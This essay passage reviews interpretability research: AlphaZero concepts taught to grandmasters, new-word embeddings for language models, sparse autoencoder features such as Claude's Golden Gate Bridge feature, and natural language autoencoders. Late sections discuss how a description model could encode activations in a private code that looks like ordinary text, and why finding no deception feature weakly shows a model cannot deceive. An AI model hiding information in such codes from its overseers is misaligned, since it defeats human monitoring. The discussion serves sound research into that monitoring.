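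For the concepts presented, the student learned more from the prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But training on the prototypes also improved its play in random positions more than training on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore have taught it something general about good chess as well as, or even instead of, a specific concept.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions along which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games. This filter removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

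The novelty score compares games, not what the players know. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely use it, because suitable positions seldom arise or the idea is too risky without a computer's ability to calculate. A high score is therefore evidence that an idea is unusual in human play, but it doesn't show that people lack the concept.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in puzzles made from the prototypes, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two players had the same set. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's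 move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept (standard error 0.12), which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant.

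That standard error is hard to reconcile with the counts. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles and with a net gain of 11, give a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of about 7, which is still some evidence of improvement but much weaker.

It is also unclear what the players learned. The study trained the student network on random positions for comparison, but it describes no similar comparison for the grandmasters. They may have just learned to look for slow, strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that players at this level already routinely search for non-obvious moves. That makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, especially since nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept. The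 final puzzles may also have been easier by chance. A future study could teach one concept to half the players and a different one to the other half, then test everyone on both.

One of the concepts shows how hard it is to say what was taught. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king.

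Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by moving the pieces to better squares. They admit that the connection between the two puzzles is not immediately clear. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards.

### Whether teaching can lead to a reduction

In all the earlier cases, people already had the concept or the mathematics when they tested whether it matched the network. Here, if the method worked, there was no human concept to recognise, so people were taught the concept instead. The evidence for a match was that they could then use what they had learned in new positions.

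This is not yet a reduction of a model's concept to a human one. A bridge principle has to link a term for the model's concept to a human term, and at the start of the experiment there was only a vector. Teaching the concept to grandmasters might supply the human term. By Freiesleben's undemanding test, a concept is human if at least one person can use it and communicate effectively about it. The grandmasters may have learned to use the concept. They called the ideas in individual puzzles "clever" and "not natural", but nobody gave the concept a name or a description that would let another player pick out new examples.

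If someone did, researchers could test whether the two concepts apply to the same things by showing a player new positions, asking which of them call for the concept, and comparing the answers with those given by the vector. The test would have to use positions that were not used in the teaching. Otherwise the player might only have memorised what the vector picks out, and the match would hold by convention, as it does when someone decides to call a unit "the airplane unit". So Schut and colleagues have enlarged the human vocabulary, or begun to, which could make a reduction possible later.

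Choosing the same move as AlphaZero is a less direct test, since two players can choose the same move for different reasons. A grandmaster could find the one right answer to the bishop puzzle by calculating the queen sacrifice move by move, without any general concept of when such plans work. Schut and colleagues also list sheer computing power as one possible source of superhuman play. A stricter test would teach a player the concept and then push AlphaZero's activations along the concept's vector. A player who had learned the concept should be able to predict how AlphaZero's choice of move would change.

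Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and argue that mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless if it were false. The grandmasters' results are encouraging, but they cover a few concepts that had already proved teachable to another network, and the pupils were among the best players in the world. The results are little evidence of whether people could learn most of what AlphaZero encodes, or whether some concepts cannot be translated at all.

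### The case for new words

Schut and colleagues avoided the problem of describing concepts by teaching them with examples. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) instead propose coining *neologisms*, or new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to convey precisely to a machine. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to coincide. Been Kim also co-wrote both AlphaZero studies, so the three papers are not independent.

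Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in a language model in 2017. Its activation correlates fairly well with whether a text is positive or negative. Researchers who call this "sentiment" are likely to assume that it works like the human concept, so Hewitt and colleagues would add a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs in ways nobody has yet discovered. This is sensible, though a label that still contains the word "sentiment" may not protect much against confirmation bias.

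They also think that new words help people describe a network at a useful level of detail. A list of every calculation in the network is exact but far too long to understand, while a remark like "AlphaZero readily sacrifices material" is too vague to predict much. Words that stay in common use tend to fall between these extremes, because people stop using words that apply to almost nothing or almost everything.

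Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any new concept by combining existing words, but argue that the description could be very long. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a definition every time, and could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for coining words, but it doesn't support the claim in their title. If a long description is always available, the existing vocabulary is adequate but inconvenient. The research on image classifiers and card shuffles fits this weaker claim, since researchers could define the new terms "high-low frequency detector" and "*ρ*-set" in existing language. AlphaZero's concepts may be a harder case, because their descriptions so far are too vague to pick out new examples.

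Hewitt and colleagues also expect larger models to move away from human concepts, rather than come to share them without special effort, because a system that can do things people cannot probably relies on distinctions people have not made. As AlphaZero's play improved, its match with Stockfish's scores for threats and material grew and then shrank, which gives this view some support. But those scores come from a simplified formula, and a network could move away from it while staying close to what grandmasters think.

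The three authors point out that a new word does not by itself explain what it refers to. They argue that a successful new word must refer to something just beyond what its learners already understand, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Schut and colleagues gave the same reason for choosing world champions as pupils.

### Teaching new words to a language model

Hewitt and colleagues tested their proposal on a language model, which converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector called an embedding. They added an embedding for a new word and trained only that embedding, using examples of better and worse answers. A user can then put the new word in an ordinary request. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good answer and helped them see what kinds of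 answers the model rated highly.

Length and variety are human concepts that already have names, so the first two words show that people can convey a human concept to a model more precisely. They do not show that people lack words for what the model encodes. Only the third word was meant to convey a machine concept to people.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) extended the method and added more tests, including one of whether the new words worked in combination. It trained words for answers that were short, that contained numbers, or that had a more complex property it called "likely", then asked for two or three of these properties at once. The model produced the requested combination more often with the new words than with a few examples in the prompt, especially when "likely" was one of the properties. This is some evidence that the new words work like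 ordinary words, which people can combine freely.

As another test, the researchers asked the model what a new word meant. For example, they trained a word to make the model give wrong answers, starting from the embedding of the unrelated word "single". They then gave the model a questionnaire that asked it, for instance, to describe the kind of answer the word refers to or to write a plan for one. Not every question produced something useful for every word, so they had a second model, Gemini, summarise all the replies. Its summary correctly described this word as producing incorrect answers. One can check such a description by putting it in a prompt in place of the word and seeing whether it has the same effect.

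The accurate description is more impressive than the wrong answers because the training rewarded the model for giving wrong answers when it saw the word, not for explaining what the word did. The model could have applied the word to the questionnaire and still described it wrongly. But the researchers had chosen the concept, so they knew what a correct description would look like. With a concept that nobody had named, they could only test a description by its effects. Gemini, which wrote the summaries, might also replace an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar one.

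Control alone is weaker evidence. Training adjusts the many numbers in an embedding until the model behaves as the researchers want, so an embedding resembles the complex alignment maps that could make even an untrained model give the right name. The new embedding might produce wrong answers by drawing on a distinction the model already makes, such as between true and false answers, or by triggering a mixture of tendencies that often lead to mistakes. Researchers could tell these apart by testing the word in tasks unlike those in its training. A model that had connected the word to *incorrect* should be able to use it to label other people's wrong answers as well as to give wrong answers itself.

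## Labels for the features of sparse autoencoders in language models

Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero one at a time. Researchers designed sparse autoencoders to list all the features in a layer at once, without first naming a concept or choosing an example of one. They are the main structure-first method in current use. Most work on them has been on language models, which read text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next token.

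### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy the activations of another network. It has one hidden layer, usually many times wider than the layer it copies, and each neuron in this hidden layer is called a feature. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction and adds the directions up:

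*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ,

where *x̂* is the copy of the activation *x*, *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, which is never negative, *d*ᵢ is its direction and *b* is a constant vector. The full list of directions is called a dictionary, because the autoencoder writes every activation as a combination of entries from it.

Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature, and *λ* sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct each activation from thousands of weakly active features, even if none of them meant anything on its own.

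In the earlier example, a layer with two neurons encodes three features along (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). An autoencoder that had learned these directions could rebuild the activation (1, 0) from the first feature alone, with a penalty of *λ*. It would need both the second and third features to rebuild (−1, 0), with a penalty of 2*λ*.

If a network encodes many rare features in superposition, the description of its activations that uses the fewest features should recover the ones the network itself uses. Researchers therefore hoped to find these features without choosing concepts first. They train the autoencoder on activations without labels, although they still choose the layer, the texts, the number of features and *λ*.

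### From feature 31,164,353 to the Golden Gate Bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the AI company Anthropic's commercial language models. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million that were active.

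One of the live features was number 31,164,353. Templeton and colleagues looked at the texts on which it was most active, found references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and named the feature after the bridge. This step shows only that references to the bridge appear where the feature is most active. They then also tried to show that such references are reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

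*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested the first claim by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it fits the highlighted words exactly). The strong activations all got high ratings. Weaker ones often occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and monuments elsewhere. The paper suggests that activation strength might encode the model's confidence that a text concerns the bridge, or how closely the subject is related to it. The autoencoder might also have separated the model's features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong.

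The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, on the forum LessWrong, takes the last possibility more seriously. It argues that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming the feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues think weak activations matter less, because the strongest ones affect behaviour most and setting small ones to zero barely harms the reconstruction. But the discussion of the post gives a good reason not to ignore weak activations. A later feature might add up the bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment, and someone who understood the bridge feature only when it was strong would not understand the later feature when both inputs were weak.

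Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure whether the feature is active every time a text mentions the bridge, because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every case, this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. So the feature doesn't just detect three English words. The check provides little evidence about how often the feature misses mentions of the bridge in general, since an encyclopedia's opening definition refers to the bridge about as clearly as any text could.

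To test the second claim, they clamped the feature, fixing its value at ten times the highest they had recorded while the model ran. Claude then began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This was a real test because the label came from texts about the bridge, while the intervention took place in conversations about other things. But the value was far outside the feature's normal range, so the result shows what the direction does when exaggerated and is weaker evidence about what the feature contributes when Claude reads an ordinary sentence about San Francisco. It also isn't obvious that the model was using a *concept* of the bridge, since a person who could think of nothing else would talk about the bridge constantly but would not usually claim to be it.

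In *Golden Gate Claude*, the announcement of a public demonstration of the clamped model, Anthropic wrote that it had found millions of concepts in Claude, one of which was "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". This is the strongest of the four claims that "is" can express. The experiments support the claims that the model carries information about the bridge and that the direction can affect what the model writes. They are also some evidence that the feature and the phrase apply to the same things, at least when the feature is strongly active. They did not test whether the feature supports the inferences that make up the rest of the concept, such as that the bridge is made of steel and that people can walk across it.

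The same study tested another label more thoroughly. One feature was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program, so it might have been a feature for Python, for typing errors or for mistakes in code. It was also active on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not when "rihgt" appeared in an English sentence. It responded to division by zero and other errors that involve no misspelling. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to a high value, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. Unlike reading the top 20 examples, each of these tests could have favoured a rival label. The researchers add that the feature probably doesn't cover every kind of error, and suspect that the model has many features for errors.

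### How a label can score well and still be wrong

Nobody can read the top examples of 12 million features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels and then score them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the main methods. In the original method, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model reads texts that activate the feature and writes a description. A second model, which sees only the description, then predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. A method from Paulo and colleagues needs less compute because it asks the second model only which texts activate the feature, or which highlighted words do.

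How well a label scores depends heavily on the choice of score and texts. In an invented example, a feature has the label "the Golden Gate Bridge", and the model predicts 10 for any passage about the bridge and 0 for anything else.

| Subject of the passage | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset at the Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | 10 |
| History of the Golden Gate Bridge | 9 | 10 |
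| Alcatraz | 2 | 0 |
| Brooklyn Bridge | 2 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 |
| Five passages on unrelated subjects | 0 each | 0 each |

The label is wrong about three of the five passages that activate the feature, but the correlation is 0.98 because the two large values dominate it. Using the label to sort the ten passages into active and inactive gives 70% accuracy. Testing it on only the two strongest passages and two of the unrelated ones gives 100%.

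Some tests fall in between, such as the one in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of language models with sparse internal activity. For each neuron, the test uses ten inactive texts and ten active ones, with the active texts sampled at random, weighted by how strongly they activate the neuron. In the invented example, passages about the bridge account for 19 of the 24 units of activation, so they would make up most of such a sample, and the label's expected score would be about 90%.

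A label can also be too broad and still get a perfect score. "Famous landmarks" would sort all ten passages correctly, because none of the five unrelated passages mentions a landmark. If the feature stayed inactive for Machu Picchu and the Taj Mahal, the label would be wrong, but a random selection of inactive texts would rarely mention either. Researchers have to choose such near misses deliberately, as Templeton and colleagues did with the typing error in English.

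*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) shows the effect of favouring strong examples by comparing scores on a mixture of top and random fragments of text with scores on random fragments alone. The scores on random fragments were significantly lower. The autoencoder's features still did better than the baselines, so their advantage did not come from the selection of examples, but the absolute scores on the mixture made the labels look more accurate than they were.

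### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues asked whether label scores could distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several untrained versions of each. One was the model before training, and others had random numbers of similar size in place of the trained weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of every version, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model label the features and test the labels.

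In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also tested a version that received a new random vector for each occurrence of a word. Its scores were close to chance, so the labelling procedure does not give every feature a high score.

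The comparison with this last version suggests an explanation. In the other random networks, "bridge" always enters as the same vector, and random weights transform that vector without erasing it. If the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists a few active features and the columns of *D* are their directions, then multiplying by any matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature in a random network that responds to "bridge", and the label "the word *bridge*" will be accurate.

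So these labels can accurately describe a pattern in the text that the network has passed along, but a good label does not show that the network has learned something. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts. In the random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few. The Golden Gate feature, which works across languages and in pictures, is unlikely to be an artefact of this kind. Heap and colleagues themselves hold that autoencoders learn more from trained models than from random ones; they are criticising average label scores.

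Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one baseline, they froze the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they froze the encoder's weights, which determine what activates each feature. In the third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, each direction could move during training, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

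They report that these baselines match ordinary autoencoders, with an average label score of 0.87 compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.73 and ordinary autoencoders 0.72 on a test of editing facts, which involves swapping features to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating its people as French speakers.

These figures come from the soft-frozen baseline, which can still learn a great deal. A direction made of 0.8 of its starting point and 0.6 of some perpendicular feature satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's layers, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen autoencoders did worse on most of the tests. They explained 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained autoencoder, and only about 30% of the features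 with a frozen encoder had label scores above 0.7. With frozen directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

The frozen baselines cast the most doubt on a test that looks for the single feature that best predicts a concept such as positive sentiment. An autoencoder with frozen random directions scored 0.70 on this test, the same as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that correlate with almost any concept by chance. Someone searching a large dictionary for a feature that matches a given word therefore has many chances to find one, even though each feature is small.

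They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common. So the method can find the true directions under favourable conditions, but a good reconstruction does not show that it has found them. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

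### Dictionaries of different sizes

If sparse autoencoders found the model's own units, a larger dictionary of features should contain every feature in a smaller one, plus those the smaller one had no room for. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by moving features between dictionaries. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and used two existing ones for Gemma 2.

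One test adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice, so the new feature has to replace the old one. Both results were common, which means that the smaller dictionaries had gaps and that many features in the larger ones were new versions of features the smaller ones already had.

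Researchers already knew that some of these new versions were narrower. Bricken and colleagues had found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three features in a larger dictionary, one of them for digits. Leask and colleagues found that features also merge. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one feature.

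The sparsity penalty encourages dictionary entries that correspond to nothing separate in the network. In the layer with two neurons, the network has only three features, and rebuilding the activation (−1, 0) from two of them incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. A fourth dictionary entry along (−1, 0) would reduce the penalty to *λ* with an equally good reconstruction, so the larger dictionary would score better on the training objective.

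Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts with labels such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled features in smaller dictionaries.

People also have concepts of different sizes. Someone can have both *landmark* and *Golden Gate Bridge* without either being the true unit, and Anthropic's smallest dictionary had a feature for tourist attractions that included the bridge. This answers the complaint that no dictionary is complete, but it does not show that a particular feature is the distinction the model makes, because that feature may appear or disappear when a researcher changes the size of the dictionary without changing the model. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing whichever size suits the task, which is sensible for a tool but gives up on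 finding the model's own units.

A feature can also fail to activate on text that fits its label. Korznikov and colleagues list several known problems with sparse autoencoders, including sensitivity to the random starting weights and "absorption", which Chanin and colleagues described. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the sparsity penalty is lower if the "short" feature also encodes the initial S and the S feature stays inactive. The S feature then appears to detect words that begin with S but misses "short", for a reason that a person would not guess from its label. Tests that sample only texts on which a feature is active cannot reveal such misses.

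### An adjective feature that changes nothing

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, looked at whether accurate labels indicate what a model uses. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages whose grammars they had written: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and simple English sentences. The models produced valid strings more than 99% of the time, so they had learned the grammars well.

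The autoencoders found features that corresponded closely to parts of these grammars. In the English model, one feature was active only on adjectives. In the arithmetic grammar, operators come before the numbers they apply to, so a reader has to track how many expressions are still needed. One feature in the arithmetic model was active exactly when one more was needed.

Clamping the counter feature had no effect. Menon and colleagues set it to its maximum, to zero and to minus its maximum while the arithmetic model completed four strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The model wrote the right number of expressions in all 12 cases. Clamping the adjective feature at evenly spaced values from minus its maximum to its maximum also barely changed the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in the generated sentences.

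By Freiesleben's second condition, neither feature represents the concept in its label. As with earlier null results, the model may have had another copy of the information, since such an important counter could well be stored in more than one place. In that case, the labelled feature is at most one part of the counter. The contrast with Golden Gate Claude is partly due to the strength of the intervention. Menon and colleagues never set a feature to a value greater in magnitude than its own maximum, whereas Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum.

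Menon and colleagues then added a term to the autoencoder's objective to encourage features with causal effects. The term mixes two tokens' feature values in some proportion and penalises the autoencoder unless the model's output is the same mixture of the two original outputs. With this term, raising the adjective feature made nouns more likely, as expected in a grammar where only a noun can follow an adjective. The sentences also became ungrammatical as soon as the effect was large. The method found causal features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs but not for nouns, and it found none in the bracket and arithmetic languages. They think it favours features that affect the output in a nearly linear way. They call the method a proof of concept, and their grammars are far simpler than real language.

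Another way to avoid features that the model doesn't use is to train the model itself to be sparse, so that its own neurons are easier to label and no autoencoder is needed. *Sparse Transformer*, from October 2026, reports an average label score of 0.866 for such a model, where guessing would give 0.5. An ordinary model with the same prediction error scored 0.605, and one of the same width scored 0.667. These comparisons show that the sparsity made the difference, which a high score alone would not. The neurons are also part of the model's computation rather than a copy of it. However, a high label score doesn't show that a neuron does what its label suggests, and the labels still rely on the same kind of test, in which texts that strongly activate the neuron count for more.

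### Features of proteins and a list that biologists had already made

Labels for text features have no independent standard to be checked against. A language model proposes the label, and a language model usually judges it. Protein language models allow a better check because biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of particular proteins do, partly from laboratory experiments and without looking at any neural network. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to predict hidden amino acids in the chain much as ordinary language models predict words.

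In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on the protein model ESM-2 and compared the features with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a database that expert curators maintain. They found that up to 2,548 features per layer corresponded closely to known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, and that these features covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 single neurons per layer matched known concepts, and they covered up to 15. Since nobody could adjust the annotations to suit the features, this is stronger evidence of a match than a label that a model wrote after reading a feature's examples.

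The list of annotations resembles the fixed list of visual concepts in Network Dissection, and the best match on it may also be wrong. If the two maximum figures came from the same layer, there would be about 18 features for each concept, which suggests that the features and the concepts do not apply to the same things. Many features are probably narrower than the annotation they match. For example, a feature might apply only to a binding site in one family of proteins. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), Etowah Adams and colleagues found features specific to single families in a larger version of ESM-2.

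Many features matched no annotation. Some may be artefacts of the autoencoder, and others may mark something real that curators have not yet recorded or that biologists have no concept for. Simon and Zou had a language model describe some of the unmatched features and suggested that features could help fill gaps in the databases. Proteins have an advantage over text here, because when a feature is active on a protein region of unknown function, biologists can test in the laboratory whether that region does what the feature's other examples do. A positive result would support the label even if no one had recognised the concept in that protein before.

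### Computation without a feature for it

A more basic objection is that much of what a model does may not involve features at all. The *strong feature hypothesis* holds that everything a model represents has its own direction, that each direction has a single meaning people could understand, and that a complete enough list of labelled features would therefore describe the whole computation. Few researchers defend it explicitly, but the hope of making a model safe by listing and checking all its features depends on it.

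The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticised a similar assumption about minds. A system can store a rule and look it up, or it can behave in accordance with the rule because of how its parts work together. Dennett called the second kind of representation tacit, and some of it seems unavoidable. If a chess player needed an inner description of how knights move before she could move one, she would also need something that could read and apply the description. Some mechanism must eventually do the right thing without consulting a further representation.

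Suppose, for example, that AlphaZero prefers one move to another because its search explored thousands of continuations and the first move led to better positions on average. The preference depends on the whole search. The network may have no direction that encodes the reason for it, in which case an autoencoder trained on the network's activations could not find one. Similarly, the networks that add by rotation have directions for sines and cosines, but their ability to add comes from how the weights combine them, so it would be odd to look for a separate feature for *addition*.

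Even when a model has a direction for something, the direction's meaning may not be apparent from the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times uses a variable to count the repetitions. The variable is a real part of the program, but someone who looked only at the texts on which its value was high would find nothing in common between them. They would have to know how the rest of the program uses the variable to understand it. Most labelling procedures describe each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, before anyone has studied its role in the model.

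Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that they don't need the strong hypothesis, only the weaker one that networks encode *many* things along directions. The weaker hypothesis has good support, including the Othello board and the directions that control whether a language model refuses a request. To show that a model has a feature for mistakes in code, it is enough to find one and test it, even if the model does other things without features. Language models may also use explicit features for more of their work than the chess examples suggest, since they don't run a separate search program each time they choose a word.

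This reply is convincing for claims about single features, but if we accept it, we can no longer conclude that a model lacks something because no feature for it was found. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in Claude's activations unexplained. The remainder could be rare features that a larger dictionary would pick up, noise, or computation that does not divide into features, and the reconstruction error would be the same in each case. A system can also do something without representing it, as a bacterium reproduces without representing reproduction as a goal. A search that finds no feature for deception is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot deceive.

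## Translating a language model's internal states into words

Sparse autoencoders produce a numbered list of features that someone then has to interpret. Two methods from 2026 produce words directly. One trains a language model to describe an activation in prose, and the other finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Neither captures everything in an activation, so what they miss might include concepts that people have no words for.

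### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they are studying. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, a few short paragraphs totalling about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this description and outputs an estimate of the original activation. The researchers test whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. They can't check the description directly because, as Anthropic explains in a summary of the work, nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

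If *h* is the activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the score is

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²)/(average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

As with *r*² for the chess probes, a perfect score is 1.

A language model that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense about it, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5. They showed Opus snippets of text and asked it to guess which features a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to write these guesses when given the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, with a penalty to keep the text readable. The finished autoencoders,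 for three Claude models, scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This method's alignment map consists of two whole language models, so it has far more freedom than the maps Sutter and colleagues used to match an algorithm to untrained models. Its main restriction is that everything has to pass through a short text.

### How false text can give a good reconstruction

Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a bread recipe" for text about greyhounds and "greyhounds" for a bread recipe. If the reconstructor had learned the same swap, it would rebuild both activations perfectly. Training rewards the two copies for using words consistently with each other, whether or not they use them as English speakers do.

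To test whether the descriptions contained a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote them before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so little of the information depends on their exact wording or order. The test shows that the reconstructor uses the meaning of the text, but it doesn't show that the text is true. The reconstructor in the example would still produce the activation for greyhounds if it were given "a bread recipe" in French.

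Other researchers deliberately tried to produce false descriptions, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For the warm start, they asked Claude to write false claims related to each snippet. After full training, this autoencoder scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with an ordinary warm start. A language model judged 0.7% of its claims to be true, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. Before reinforcement learning, the ordinary one's figure was 21%.

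A few true details may be enough for a good reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the end of the snippet correctly even when told to write only falsehoods, and an autoencoder trained with only the paragraph about the last word scored 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn, as in the greyhound example.

These percentages come from a small model and a fifth of the usual training data, and the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. In its descriptions, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading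 the descriptions for recurring themes.

### Testing claims about the model itself

Readers can check claims about the text directly, but claims about the model's internal state need indirect tests. One of the best came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its internal state mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language, and they searched for such data and found it. The descriptions had suggested a hypothesis that could be checked outside the model, and the search could have found no such data.

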